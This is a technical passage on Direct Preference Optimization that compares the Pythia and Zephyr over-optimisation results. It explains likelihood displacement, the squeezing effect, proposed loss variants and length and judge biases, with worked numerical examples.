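The Pythia and Zephyr experiments differ in many ways at once:

| | Pythia runs (2024) | Zephyr-7B (2023) |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | Pythia, with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters | Mistral 7B |
| Task | Summarising Reddit posts | General chat |
| SFT data | Reddit summaries | Filtered UltraChat dialogues |
| Preference data | 92,000 pairs with human labels | Roughly 60,000 pairs with GPT-4 labels |
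| Peak learning rate | $5\times10^{-7}$ | $5\times10^{-7}$ |
| β | Seven values | 0.1 |
| Batch size | 128 | 32 |
| Length of run | One epoch, about 720 updates | Three epochs, about 5,800 updates |
| Judge | GPT-4 Turbo, comparing with a human-written summary | GPT-4, grading answers or comparing them with an older model's |

The Pythia and Zephyr runs used the same learning rate, so it can't explain their opposite results. A low rate may have been necessary for Zephyr's success, as Lambert suspected, but the Pythia runs show that it isn't sufficient. The optimisers differed (RMSProp for Pythia, AdamW for Zephyr), but both rescale updates by the recent size of the gradients, so this seems unlikely to matter much. The length of the runs makes the results harder to explain, since Tunstall and colleagues made eight times as many updates to Zephyr and saw no decline.

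β could explain part of the difference. The runs that peaked after a quarter of an epoch were those with a loose KL constraint, which means a low β, and Zephyr's β of 0.1 may have kept it on the safe side of the hump. Against this, Hugging Face's later one-epoch model with β = 0.01 performed comparably, so a low β evidently doesn't ruin a chat model on UltraFeedback within one epoch. It remains possible that this later model was better still at some earlier point, since Hugging Face compared finished models and not checkpoints within the epoch.

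The base model is a more promising explanation. Pythia 6.9B is almost as large as Mistral 7B but much less capable. Over-optimisation was worse in the smaller Pythia models, so a stronger model might well reach its peak later. However, the Pythia experiment varied only size, so it doesn't show whether capability has the same effect.

The task may matter as well. Summarising Reddit posts is narrow, and the Pythia models had already been trained on it during SFT. They may have had little left to learn after 23,000 pairs, in which case further training could only exaggerate what they had already learned. UltraFeedback covers a much wider range of requests, and Zephyr's SFT model had more room to improve. The Gemma experiment suggests that a broader task doesn't by itself prevent over-optimisation, but it compared values of β and does not show how soon quality peaked.

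Some of the difference between the Pythia and Zephyr results could come from what each study was able to detect rather than from what happened to the models. In the Pythia study, people labelled the pairs and GPT-4 judged the summaries, so fitting the labels more closely could lower the win rate wherever their choices differed. For Zephyr, GPT-4 did both the labelling and the judging, so the benchmarks could have missed a similar decline.

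A smaller difference is the sampling temperature. Rafailov and colleagues used 1.0, which leaves the model's token probabilities unchanged. Developers often use lower temperatures for chat, which favour the most probable tokens. If training has moved some probability to strange responses, sampling at 1.0 will produce more of them.

### Tests on newer and larger models

The Pythia results date from 2024, when the models were already small by the standards of the time. Rafailov and colleagues lacked the computing power to test larger models, which they named as the obvious next step. Two studies from 2026 each hold part of the comparison fixed.

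Pipano, Sabach and colleagues (2026), in *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences*, used the same Reddit summarisation task but started from Llama 3 8B Instruct, a far stronger model than any in the Pythia family. They trained for four epochs, again with GPT-4 as the judge, and report that DPO was less robust to over-optimisation than the new loss they propose. A stronger starting model did not eliminate the problem on this task, which counts against the simplest version of the capability explanation. But training lasted four times as long as in the Pythia runs, so a stronger model could still peak later.

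Barla and colleagues trained under conditions closer to Zephyr's. They used UltraFeedback with β = 0.1, as Tunstall and colleagues had done. They started from four models: two SFT models that Hugging Face published as part of its Zephyr work, an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model, and Yi-34B. After every epoch, they used Llama 3 70B Instruct to compare each model's answers to AlpacaEval's instructions with its answers before DPO.

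The win rate rose for the first few epochs and then dropped off markedly, on every model they tried.

As with Zephyr, training past the first epoch on the same preference data improved the answers, but this time the judge was not the model that had labelled the pairs. This makes it harder to attribute Zephyr's gains to GPT-4 favouring the same traits as a judge that it had favoured when labelling the data, although two judge models can share a bias, such as one towards long answers.

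The drop is a reason not to read too much into Zephyr's results, because its developers stopped training after three epochs. If general chat quality rises and then falls as summarisation quality did, but peaks later, they may have stopped before or near the peak. Tülu 2 70B's gains shrank from epoch to epoch, which could mean that the model was also near its peak or that its benchmark score was close to the maximum.

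The study also rules out some of the possible explanations for the Pythia results. Quality eventually fell on a broad chat task, with capable models of up to 34 billion parameters and with β at 0.1, so none of these conditions prevents over-optimisation. Over-optimisation doesn't require high-temperature sampling either, since these models always chose the most probable token. How soon the fall begins seems to vary.

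The number of epochs in this study may not apply to Zephyr's recipe. The learning rate was $10^{-5}$, twenty times Zephyr's. The training updated only LoRA adapters, small sets of weights added to a frozen model, which usually need a higher rate than full training. Tunstall and colleagues didn't try LoRA, though they expected it to give similar results. Each run also used a single random seed. The DPO runs were the baseline for a new method whose claimed main advantage is avoiding over-optimisation, so the researchers had no particular reason to search for settings that would let DPO train longer before over-optimising.

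A direct test would rerun Zephyr's recipe for six or more epochs and change nothing else. This needs a new run because the original's learning rate had fallen to zero by the end of the third epoch. Scoring checkpoints within the first epoch too, with a judge other than GPT-4, would show whether chat quality had an early peak that Zephyr's developers missed. The Pythia and Zephyr studies would then differ only in model, task and labels. Swapping these one at a time would take a handful of runs of a few hours each.

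## Why the chosen response can become less likely

During DPO training, the chosen responses often become less probable, even as the model gets better at ranking them above the rejected ones. The loss allows this because it depends only on the gap between the two log-ratios.

Suppose β = 0.1 and a pair ends training with a log-ratio of −20 for the chosen response and −60 for the rejected one. The gap is 40, so the margin is 4 and the loss is 0.018, down from 0.693 at the start. Yet the chosen response is $e^{20}$ (about 485 million) times less probable than under the reference model. Log-ratios of +20 and −20 would give the same loss, because the gap would still be 40.

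Over 200 tokens, a log-ratio of −20 is an average fall in probability of only about 10% per token. But the probabilities of all possible responses must add up to 1, so other responses gain whatever probability the two in the pair lose. In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) call the fall in the chosen response's probability "likelihood displacement". They describe it as benign if the responses that gain probability are about as good as the chosen one, and catastrophic if those responses are much worse.

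### When the two responses are similar

Each DPO update pushes the chosen response's probability up and the rejected one's down, so it may seem that the chosen response could only rise. But both pushes act on the same weights. Let $g_c$ and $g_r$ be the gradients of the two log-probabilities. After a small step of gradient descent on one pair, the chosen response's log-probability changes in proportion to

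$$\|g_c\|^2-g_c\cdot g_r$$

The first term is the direct effect of pushing the chosen response's probability up. The second is a side effect of pushing the rejected response's probability down, and it is large when the same weights make both responses probable. If the chosen response's gradient has length 1 and the rejected response's gradient points the same way with length 2, the total is $1-2=-1$, and the chosen response becomes less probable.

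Razin and colleagues showed that this can happen with a single prompt and one-token answers. The model had to say whether it agreed with a statement. They first trained it with SFT on the preferred tokens, then ran DPO on one randomly chosen prompt. These are averages over ten runs:

| Model | Chosen | Rejected | Largest fall in the chosen token's probability | Some of the tokens that gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
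| Llama 3 8B | Yes | No | 99% to 3% | yes |
| Llama 3 8B | Sure | Yes | 98% to 39% | sure, Maybe, No, Never |
| Gemma 2B | No | Never | 65% to 44% | no, yes, Yeah |
| OLMo 1B | No | Never | 85% to 1% | Yes |

In the first row, the displacement is benign because the probability moved to another spelling of the same word. In the last row, a model that learned to prefer "No" to "Never" became much more likely to answer "Yes". Earlier researchers had attributed displacement to limited model capacity or to interactions between many examples and tokens, but this experiment shows that displacement can occur without any of these.

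The chosen response can become less likely because of how a model scores tokens. The model represents the text so far as a list of numbers, called a hidden state, and compares this with a fixed list for each token. The better the match, the higher the token's score, or logit. When DPO trains on a pair of one-token responses, it moves the hidden state in the direction of the chosen token's list minus the rejected token's.

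A one-number version shows how "Yes" can gain. Let the lists be +1 for "Yes", −1 for "No" and −2 for "Never", which is a stronger negative. "No" minus "Never" is $-1-(-2)=+1$, which points towards "Yes". With invented starting probabilities, training has this effect:

| Movement of the hidden state | No (chosen) | Never (rejected) | Yes | Gap between log-ratios |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 10% | 10% | 0 |
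| 1 | 51% | 2% | 47% | 1 |
| 2 | 13% | 0.2% | 87% | 2 |

The gap between the log-probabilities of the chosen and rejected responses grows steadily, so the DPO loss falls at every step, even as the model changes its answer to the opposite of the one it was supposed to learn.

For longer responses, Razin and colleagues derived a score that predicts which pairs will cause displacement. Add up the hidden states along the chosen response to get $H_c$, and along the rejected response to get $H_r$. The centred hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score is

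$$\text{CHES}=H_c\cdot H_r-\|H_c\|^2$$

This score has the same form as the expression for a single training step, with the sign reversed and hidden states in place of gradients. A high score means that the chosen response is more likely to lose probability. The derivation assumes that training can adjust each hidden state independently, which isn't true of a real network. Even so, the score identified the pairs that contributed most to displacement in UltraFeedback and another preference dataset, but other measures of similarity did not.

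### The squeezing effect

The chosen response can also lose probability when it doesn't resemble the rejected one. Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, trace this to the softmax, which turns logits into probabilities. To make one token less likely, training lowers its logit and raises the others in proportion to their current probabilities, so the most probable of them gets the largest increase.

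The result depends heavily on which token training pushes against. Here is one large step on an invented distribution:

| Token | Before | After a push against D | After a push against A |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 80.3% | 59.5% |
| B | 20% | 13.9% | 28.0% |
| C | 9% | 5.6% | 11.3% |
| D | 1% | 0.2% | 1.2% |

When training pushes down A, which was already likely, A's probability spreads over the alternatives. When training pushes down D, which was already unlikely, probability moves from B and C to A, although the push did not target any of those three. Ren and Sutherland call this the squeezing effect. If the chosen response uses B or C, training also pushes that response up, but this may not be enough to offset the loss.

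The effect should be worst on pairs written by other models, because both responses may be very unlikely under the model being trained. On-policy data is safer, since a model rarely samples a response to which it assigns very low probability. DPO's weighting of pairs does not solve the problem, because every pair starts with the same weight, however improbable its rejected response is. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025), a study of models that process images as well as text, also attributes squeezing to these improbable rejected responses and finds that the weighting is often too weak to suppress their effect.

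Ren and Sutherland tracked many variants of the chosen and rejected responses during DPO, and none of them became more probable. The probability moved instead to whatever was already most likely under the model. They suggest this may explain why some models repeat phrases after preference training.

They also found that the chosen response lost more probability when SFT had lasted longer before DPO. This might help explain the exception in the Zephyr experiments, where longer DPO training lowered the scores of models with more than one epoch of SFT. A heavily fine-tuned model tends to concentrate its probability on fewer outputs, which makes squeezing stronger. Tunstall and colleagues did not report how the chosen responses' probabilities changed in those runs, so this remains a guess.

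*Gradient-Gated DPO* (Mouiche and Bahi, 2026) measured the effect in a 410-million-parameter Pythia model trained on Anthropic's HH dataset. On average, DPO lowered the log-probability of the chosen responses by 11.90 and of the rejected ones by 26.35, while that of the model's own most probable output rose by 5.85. But in a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model, the chosen responses' log-probability fell by only 0.06 on the same dataset and rose by 1.13 on UltraFeedback.

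### Many policies with the same loss

Even without similar responses or squeezing, the preference data would not determine where the probability should go. Rafailov and colleagues illustrate this in the Pythia study with three possible responses, A, B and C. Suppose the reference model gives each of them a third, and the dataset contains two contradictory labels, one preferring A to B and the other B to A. The best margin between A and B is zero, so any policy that gives them equal probabilities minimises the loss:

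| Policy | A | B | C | Mean DPO loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Splits its answers between A and B | 50% | 50% | 0% | 0.693 |
| Gives A and B a little probability | 0.1% | 0.1% | 99.8% | 0.693 |
| Always answers C (as a limit) | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0.693 |

Nobody has compared C with anything, yet a model that always answers C fits the labels as well as one that never does. (At exactly zero the log-ratios of A and B are undefined, so the last row is the limit of policies like the one above it.)

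In Song and colleagues' coverage example, a tenth of the probability moved to a response outside the data, whereas here all of it does. The contradictory labels matter only because they give the loss a minimum at a finite margin. With the single label "A beats B", probability can still move to a response outside the data in the same way.

With one pair of responses per prompt, each label constrains only the difference between the two responses' log-probabilities and leaves their sum unconstrained. A dataset of 60,000 pairs therefore has 120,000 log-probabilities but only 60,000 differences to fit.

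This shows which policies are possible, but training might still avoid the bad ones. Rafailov and colleagues tested whether it does, using a small recurrent network that chose one of three actions at each step. They gave it a single preference between two sequences of actions, ran SFT on the preferred sequence, then trained with DPO, IPO or SLiC. With all three losses, both sequences in the pair became less probable, and sequences outside the data gained substantial probability. IPO's finite target therefore does not prevent displacement, and Razin and colleagues found the same in their one-token experiments.

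Pipano and colleagues reach a related result from the RLHF objective. They prove that the DPO loss also corresponds to a version of that objective whose KL penalty covers only the responses in the dataset. If some response outside the data has at least as high a reward as those in it, the best policy for this version gives every response in the data, including the chosen ones, at most $1/e$, or about 37%, of its reference probability. This is because a response whose probability is $t$ times its reference probability contributes $t\ln t$ to the KL penalty, weighted by its reference probability, and $t\ln t$ is lowest at $t=1/e$.

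### Why some fall is expected

A fall in the chosen response's probability doesn't have to mean that training has gone wrong. If SFT trained the reference model on the chosen responses, they resemble samples from it. The average log-ratio of such samples is

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right]=-\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi_\theta\big)$$

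For any response, the log-ratio is the log of the trained model's probability divided by the reference model's. Its average over responses sampled from the reference model is the negative of a KL divergence, with the two models in the opposite order from the usual penalty. A KL divergence is never negative, so the average log-ratio starts at zero and can never rise above it. If the reference model gives two answers 50% each and training moves them to 90% and 10%, the average log-ratio is $0.5\ln1.8+0.5\ln0.2\approx-0.51$, even if the change is exactly what the developers wanted.

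In the Pythia study, win rates rose and then fell as the chosen responses on held-out prompts became less likely. They followed the same pattern when plotted against the usual KL divergence. Rafailov and colleagues conclude that, in the standard pipeline, the chosen responses must lose some probability for the model to improve.

The argument is weaker when the chosen responses don't come from the reference model. Zephyr's reference model was fine-tuned on UltraChat, while the chosen responses came from the pool of models used to build UltraFeedback. The average log-ratio for those responses could have risen, since the reference model had not been fitted to them. The argument also applies only to the average log-ratio, and does not show that the responses gaining probability are good.

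### Likelihood and quality in 7B and 35B models

In *Understanding Likelihood Over-optimisation in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Shi, Land and colleagues (2024) tested whether keeping the chosen response probable makes a better chat model. They trained 7- and 35-billion-parameter versions of Cohere's Command R for one epoch on UltraFeedback and on a larger private dataset. They used DPO, IPO and a hinge loss, with six settings for each. During training, they measured the average log-probability per token of the chosen responses in the validation set.

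To measure quality, the researchers compared the models' answers to 433 varied prompts with those of GPT-3.5 Turbo and other chat models. They estimated the probability of winning each comparison using scores from a reward model that ranked first on RewardBench at the time.

A higher likelihood for the chosen responses did not reliably mean better answers. For both model sizes, a curve fitted the relationship between this likelihood and win probability about 25% better than a straight line. The best checkpoints often had moderate likelihoods for both the chosen and the rejected responses, rather than the highest for the chosen and the lowest for the rejected. Very large gaps between the two likelihoods were associated with worse answers, especially after 1,000 steps of DPO or IPO.

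On UltraFeedback, 1,000 steps at Shi and colleagues' batch size of 32 is about halfway through the first epoch. Tunstall and colleagues used the same batch size and source dataset to train Zephyr, and its scores held up over three epochs. But Shi and colleagues' learning rates were 10 and 20 times Zephyr's, which supports Lambert's suspicion that Zephyr's low learning rate mattered.

Models that assigned a lower likelihood to the chosen responses used a wider range of phrases across prompts, and early in training they also had a higher win probability, but those that assigned a higher likelihood scored better on two sets of factual questions. A developer who wants accurate recall may therefore prefer a smaller drop in this likelihood than one who wants varied prose.

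Answer length probably doesn't explain the relationship between likelihood and win probability, because neither model showed a significant correlation between the likelihood of the chosen response and the length of its answers. The judge is a bigger concern, since it was a reward model rather than people.

### Two warning signs

A moderate fall in the chosen response's likelihood can help, so Shi and colleagues looked for two signs that the fall had gone too far, both based on the ten most probable next tokens at each position.

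The first is a fall in the entropy of those ten tokens, after an initial rise. Entropy measures how evenly the probability is spread:

$$H=-\sum_{i=1}^{10}p_i\log_2 p_i$$

An example with two tokens shows why entropy can rise and then fall. Suppose the chosen response's token starts at 90% and an alternative at 10%, which gives an entropy of 0.47 bits. As the chosen token loses probability, entropy rises, reaching its maximum of 1 bit when the two are equal. If training continues until the alternative has 90%, entropy falls back to 0.47 bits. Entropy therefore peaks at the point where the model starts to favour another token over the chosen response's. In the DPO and IPO runs, this peak often coincided with the peak in win probability.

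The second sign appeared with the hinge loss. Entropy kept rising in those runs, but the total probability of the top ten tokens shrank, so the model was more likely to sample a token outside them. Shi and colleagues warn that this makes the output more random and can cause the model to switch languages mid-answer.

The squeezing effect doesn't fully predict this pattern. If training only moved probability to the output already most likely, entropy would fall from the start, but in the DPO and IPO runs it rose first. Squeezing may become important only later, or it may apply mainly to very unlikely rejected responses. Ren and Sutherland acknowledge that the effect is more complicated when a pair includes upward and downward pushes over many tokens.

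### When worse responses gain

The responses that gain probability may be about as good as the chosen ones on general chat prompts, but on narrower tasks they may be the responses the developers wanted to prevent.

Razin and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B Instruct with DPO to refuse unsafe requests, but its refusal rate on SORRY-Bench, a set of such requests, fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. The training had moved probability away from the preferred refusals and towards answers that complied. This can happen when both responses in a pair are refusals, much as it can with "No" and "Never", because the features that distinguish the better refusal from the worse one may point towards compliance.

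Neither a rising margin nor the chosen likelihood alone would show that the model had started complying with the request. The chosen likelihood can fall by the same amount whether the model complies or refuses in different words.

Mathematics is also vulnerable, because a right solution and a wrong one can differ by a single digit. Suppose the chosen solution includes "17 × 4 = 68" and the rejected one is identical except that it has "17 × 4 = 58". The model gives the same probabilities to the tokens before the differing digit, so these cancel out of the margin. At that digit, training makes the 6 more likely and the 5 less likely. The tokens after it are the same in both solutions, so training raises their probabilities in one context and lowers them in an almost identical one. The loss doesn't ensure that the increase outweighs the decrease, so the model can become less likely to complete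 the correct solution.

*Smaug* (Pal, Karkhanis and colleagues, 2024) reports that displacement occurs on common datasets, particularly those where the two responses in a pair differ by only a few edits. This agrees with Razin and colleagues' finding about similar responses, although counting edits is a cruder measure of similarity than the CHES score, because two refusals can share few words and still have similar hidden states.

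### A fall that did not reverse

Pipano and colleagues checked whether chosen responses that became less likely recovered later in training, which might make the fall harmless. In their four-epoch run on Reddit summaries with Llama 3 8B Instruct, 99.63% of the chosen responses that became less likely in the first epoch became even less likely in each of the next three.

The DPO loss gives little reason to expect the chosen response's probability to recover, because the loss can already be small when both responses have become improbable. But the finding comes from one dataset and from training only LoRA adapters with a low β of 0.01, so the figure may differ with other data or training settings.

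In the same experiment, the DPO model's summaries got steadily worse. GPT-4 compared them with those of the model before DPO, alongside summaries from SquaredPO, a new loss that Pipano and colleagues designed to resist displacement:

| Epochs of training | DPO win rate | SquaredPO win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51.8% | 50.8% |
| 2 | 45.0% | 50.6% |
| 4 | 34.7% | 51.0% |

With SquaredPO, only 4.21% of the chosen responses that fell in the first epoch kept falling in the next three.

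These results link continued displacement with worse summaries but don't prove that one caused the other. The DPO model was moving away from its reference throughout. Displacement is only one part of that movement, and SquaredPO limits both.

### Adding a likelihood term

The simplest remedy is to add an SFT term for the chosen response:

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}-\lambda\log\pi_\theta(y_c\mid x)$$

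A negative log-likelihood term on the chosen response, weighted by λ, can be added to the DPO loss. Shi and colleagues list Llama 3.1 and Nvidia's Nemotron among the models trained with such a term. It pushes the chosen log-probability up with constant strength, whereas DPO's push shrinks as the margin grows. At a margin of 4 with β = 0.1, DPO's push is 0.0018, so even a λ of 0.01 would make the added term's push more than five times as strong.

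This does not necessarily improve the answers. Shi and colleagues tried four values of λ with each of three values of β. When the term hardly changed the chosen likelihood, it hardly changed the win probability either, but it could also raise the likelihood too far and make the answers worse.

For the refusal problem, Razin and colleagues got better results by removing pairs with high CHES scores than by adding an SFT term. Filtering removes the pairs that push probability towards compliance, while the SFT term is only meant to offset their effect. But filtering also discards information. If two answers differ only in one crucial fact, the preference between them may be the one a developer wants the model to learn.

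Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment*, try to keep this information. Their method, ComPO, separates out pairs whose two responses have similar likelihoods and applies small random changes to the model's output layer. It checks whether each change made the chosen response more probable and the rejected one less so, then combines the results into an update. A change that makes both responses less probable doesn't count as progress, although it could under DPO. They report better length-controlled win rates than existing methods on models from several families.

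### DPO-Positive

Pal and colleagues instead penalise the model only if the chosen response falls below its reference probability. Their loss, DPO-Positive, subtracts a penalty from the gap between the log-ratios:

$$\text{margin}=\beta\left(\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_c\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_c\mid x)}-\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_r\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_r\mid x)}-\lambda\max\left(0,\log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_c\mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y_c\mid x)}\right)\right)$$

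In the opening example, the log-ratios were −20 and −60. With λ = 5, the penalty is 100, so the margin changes from 4 to −6 and the loss from 0.018 to about 6. The pair again produces a large gradient, which mainly raises the probability of the chosen response. If the chosen response is already more probable than under the reference model, the penalty is zero and the loss is the same as DPO's.

The penalty discourages displacement but doesn't rule it out. With λ = 5, the margin can still be positive if the rejected response's log-probability falls more than six times as far as the chosen one's.

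Pal and colleagues report that DPO-Positive outperformed DPO on many datasets and tasks, including datasets whose paired responses differed a lot. With all else equal, a model trained with it also scored higher on MT-Bench. The MT-Bench score is better evidence than a higher likelihood alone because it measures the model's answers.

### Proposals from 2026

SquaredPO changes the penalty for moving away from the reference model from $t\ln t$ to $(\ln t)^2/2$. The new penalty is lowest at $t=1$, so lowering the probability of every response in the data no longer has an advantage. In effect, β becomes larger for a response that loses probability. At a log-ratio of −2, it is $e^2$, or about 7.4, times the original setting.

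The same change applies to rejected responses, so the model can reach a large margin without changing much. With β = 0.01 and the chosen response unchanged, the rejected response's log-ratio must fall to −500 for a margin of 5 under DPO, but only to about −4.7 under SquaredPO. This may be why SquaredPO's win rates stayed close to 50%, since a model that had barely changed would also score about 50%. After one epoch, it matched DPO on MT-Bench (7.924 against 7.925) and was slightly behind on length-controlled AlpacaEval (29.2% against 29.6%). Its measured advantage is protection during longer training, and it did not beat DPO's best result.

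Mouiche and Bahi's Gate-DPO weakens the push against a rejected response once that response is already unlikely. It multiplies the rejected log-ratio by a number between 0 and 1 that depends on the rejected response's typical token probability. At the default setting, the multiplier is 0.99 when that probability is 20%, 0.5 when it is 10%, and 0.02 when it is 2%.

They compared it on the 410-million-parameter Pythia model with IPO and with two other variants of DPO. Cal-DPO steers the implicit rewards towards fixed targets, and DPO-Shift weakens the rejected term by the same amount for every pair. The table gives average changes in log-probability, with the gap not multiplied by β:

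| Method | Gap between chosen and rejected | Chosen responses | Unrelated responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | +14.45 | −11.90 | −27.55 |
| DPO-Shift | +14.81 | −10.60 | −25.07 |
| IPO | +8.48 | −0.95 | −7.82 |
| Cal-DPO | +7.77 | +1.03 | −3.02 |
| Gate-DPO | +8.48 | +1.17 | −1.42 |

DPO has the most displacement and nearly the largest margin between chosen and rejected responses, so a developer who chose a method by its margin would pick one of the two worst by the other measures. Gate-DPO and IPO reach the same margin, but only Gate-DPO makes the chosen responses more likely. Cal-DPO does almost as well on the likelihood of the chosen responses without a gate.

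Removing the push against rejected responses altogether would be a mistake. *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* (2025) reports that turning it off early in DPO training lowered the win rate, and suggests that this push may partly explain why DPO generalises better than SFT.

*Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) proposes changing the optimiser while still training the model against rejected responses. According to its analysis, this training makes the model's errors grow fastest in directions where the loss curves sharply. The proposed change is to use sharpness-aware minimisation, an existing technique that steers training away from such directions.

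The evidence that Gate-DPO improves answers is still limited. With GPT-4 and GPT-5.4 as judges, the gated models beat their ungated versions in all 32 comparisons, with win rates from 52.0% to 68.7%. But all the comparisons used the same 30 prompts, and a win rate near 50% on 30 prompts has a standard error of about 9 percentage points. Mouiche and Bahi name human judgements, AlpacaEval and MT-Bench as the next tests.

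## Damage that chat benchmarks can miss

A model can get worse while its chat score holds or rises, either because the judge scores the change favourably or because none of the questions test for it. For instance, GPT-4 tends to give padded answers higher scores when used as a judge, and a benchmark of English questions can't detect that a model has lost its ability to use Finnish.

The remedy depends on the cause. If a model has memorised particular pairs, fewer epochs or more varied data should help. If the pairs have a flaw, such as a slight bias towards long answers, a model can learn it from pairs it sees only once, and more data of the same kind will reinforce it. If training on chat has made a model forget something it learned earlier, developers can mix some of the earlier training data back in.

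### Longer answers

People slightly prefer longer answers. In Anthropic's HH dataset, the chosen responses average 79.6 tokens and the rejected ones 75.7. For Reddit summaries, the averages are 37.9 and 35.2. But Park, Rafailov and colleagues trained a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model on each dataset for *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, and both models' answers were about twice as long as those in the data.

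Repeated pairs can't explain the longer answers, because on HH the answers had nearly doubled in length within the first 10% of the first epoch, before training repeated any pairs. The win rate peaked at the same point. The model also amplified the length bias in the data, where the difference was only 5% to 8%.

Park and colleagues looked for the cause in the implicit reward, which had little or no relationship with length on responses from the dataset. But length explained 30–46% of the reward's variance on the model's own responses, so a check on held-out pairs would have missed the problem.

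Some of that correlation would appear even in a model with no preference for length. A response's log-ratio is a sum over its tokens, and when the trained model writes the response, each token adds a positive amount on average (the average is a KL divergence). Longer responses therefore tend to have higher implicit rewards. The doubling in length is firmer evidence of a problem than the correlation.

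The loss itself may favour longer answers. *Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) argues that DPO's optimisation is sensitive to length, and reports that a modified loss made answers 10–40% shorter while improving performance.

In the later Pythia study, Rafailov and colleagues fitted a regression for each model size and checkpoint, using the model's own answers to held-out prompts:

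$$\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}=\gamma\,|y|+\varepsilon$$

Here $|y|$ is the number of tokens, $\gamma$ is the slope and $\varepsilon$ is what length doesn't explain. Length explained much more of the variation in the 1-billion-parameter model than in the larger ones, and more in models that had moved only a little from the reference. Rafailov and colleagues suggest that a model with limited capacity, or little room to move away from the reference, relies on the simplest feature. That would fit the early jump in length on HH.

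Park and colleagues' remedy adds a length term to the DPO margin $m$:

$$m+\alpha\big(|y_c|-|y_r|\big)$$

With α = 0.01, a pair whose chosen response is 100 tokens longer starts with a margin of 1, so its weight in the gradient is 0.27 instead of 0.5. If the chosen response is 100 tokens shorter, the weight is 0.73. Training therefore depends more on pairs whose chosen response is the shorter one.

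After two epochs on HH, the model with this term had a higher win rate than the standard one, with answers almost half as long and less than 40% of the KL divergence. The result is more convincing because the judge, GPT-4, tends to favour longer answers. But when Rafailov and colleagues tried the same term on Reddit summaries, it didn't prevent over-optimisation and may have made it worse, so DPO was evidently exaggerating something besides length.

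### Correcting the judge

Length-controlled AlpacaEval tackles the bias in the judge instead of the model. To test it, Dubois and colleagues told models to answer either as concisely or in as much detail as possible:

| Model | Win rate | Concise | Standard | Detailed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo (the baseline) | Original | 22.9% | 50.0% | 64.3% |
| GPT-4 Turbo (the baseline) | Length-controlled | 41.9% | 50.0% | 51.6% |
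| GPT-4 (June 2023) | Original | 9.4% | 15.8% | 23.2% |
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | Length-controlled | 21.6% | 30.2% | 33.8% |
| Claude 2.1 | Original | 9.2% | 15.7% | 24.4% |
| Claude 2.1 | Length-controlled | 18.2% | 25.3% | 30.3% |

Under the original scoring, adding one sentence to the prompt moved Claude 2.1 from level with GPT-4 to almost 9 points ahead of GPT-4's standard answers. Length control reduced the gain to 5 points.

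The models that lost the most places under the new scoring were open models trained with RLHF. Dubois and colleagues consider this consistent with developers having exploited the judge's bias, perhaps unintentionally. Large increases in length aren't inevitable, though. In Interconnects, Lambert notes that Tülu 2 was much less wordy than other open models, for reasons his team couldn't explain.

The correction also covers only length, so a model can still gain from any other bias in the judge.

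### Flaws planted in the data

It is hard to know which features of real preference data a model should ignore, so Shuieh, Singhal and colleagues (2025) deliberately added spurious correlations to the training data in *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models*. They trained Llama models with 3, 8 and 70 billion parameters using SFT, DPO or KTO, a relative of DPO that learns from responses individually labelled as good or bad.

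In some datasets, the chosen answers contained an irrelevant feature, such as a date. In others, the right answers covered an unnaturally narrow range. For example, a maths problem might end with an instruction to divide the result by 20, so that the answer fell between 1 and 5. The flaw affected either 10% or 90% of the training data, and the test questions were more varied. These are some of the results, averaged over the three models:

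| Task and flaw | SFT accuracy, 10% → 90% | DPO | KTO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths, answers only from 1 to 5 | 53.8% → 64.3% | 78.7% → 77.9% | 80.0% → 75.1% |
| Questions on a document, chosen answers contain a date | 39.9% → 42.3% | 31.1% → 30.2% | 30.4% → 31.7% |
| Questions on a document, chosen answer is always "no answer" | 46.5% → 10.8% | 30.9% → 28.4% | 30.7% → 20.0% |

SFT collapsed in the last row because the model learned what its data taught, and most of the examples taught it not to answer. DPO's average accuracy never changed by more than 3 percentage points across all nine datasets.

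DPO's apparent robustness may only mean that training changed the models very little. DPO ran for one epoch with a learning rate of $3\times10^{-6}$ and a large batch size of 512, while SFT ran for three epochs at nearly seven times that learning rate. On document questions, DPO's average stayed between 28% and 31% whatever the flaw, usually well below SFT's. The results include no scores from before training, so we can't tell whether DPO resisted the flaws or taught the models little at all.

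Accuracy scores can also fail to reflect a bad habit. For example, a model that adds a needless date to every answer still gets full marks if its answers are right.

### A narrower range of answers

Some loss of variety would occur even with perfect data and no memorisation. As *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (2025) explains, the objective behind RLHF and DPO greatly over-represents majority preferences. Suppose 60% of people prefer one of two synonyms, and the reference model uses each half the time. With β = 0.1, the best policy uses the favourite with probability

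$$\frac{0.6^{10}}{0.6^{10}+0.4^{10}}\approx98\%$$

The training target turns a mild preference into a near-certainty. More pairs or fewer repetitions wouldn't change that target, although stopping early might leave the model short of it. With β = 1, the model would use the favourite 60% of the time.

*Direct Diversity Optimization for Diverse Successful Trajectories in Preference Post-Training* (2026) summarises earlier findings that both RLHF and DPO make outputs less diverse than the base model's. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) cites work that found the steepest drop in diversity at the DPO stage. It also cites work suggesting that raising the sampling temperature can't restore the diversity lost in training.

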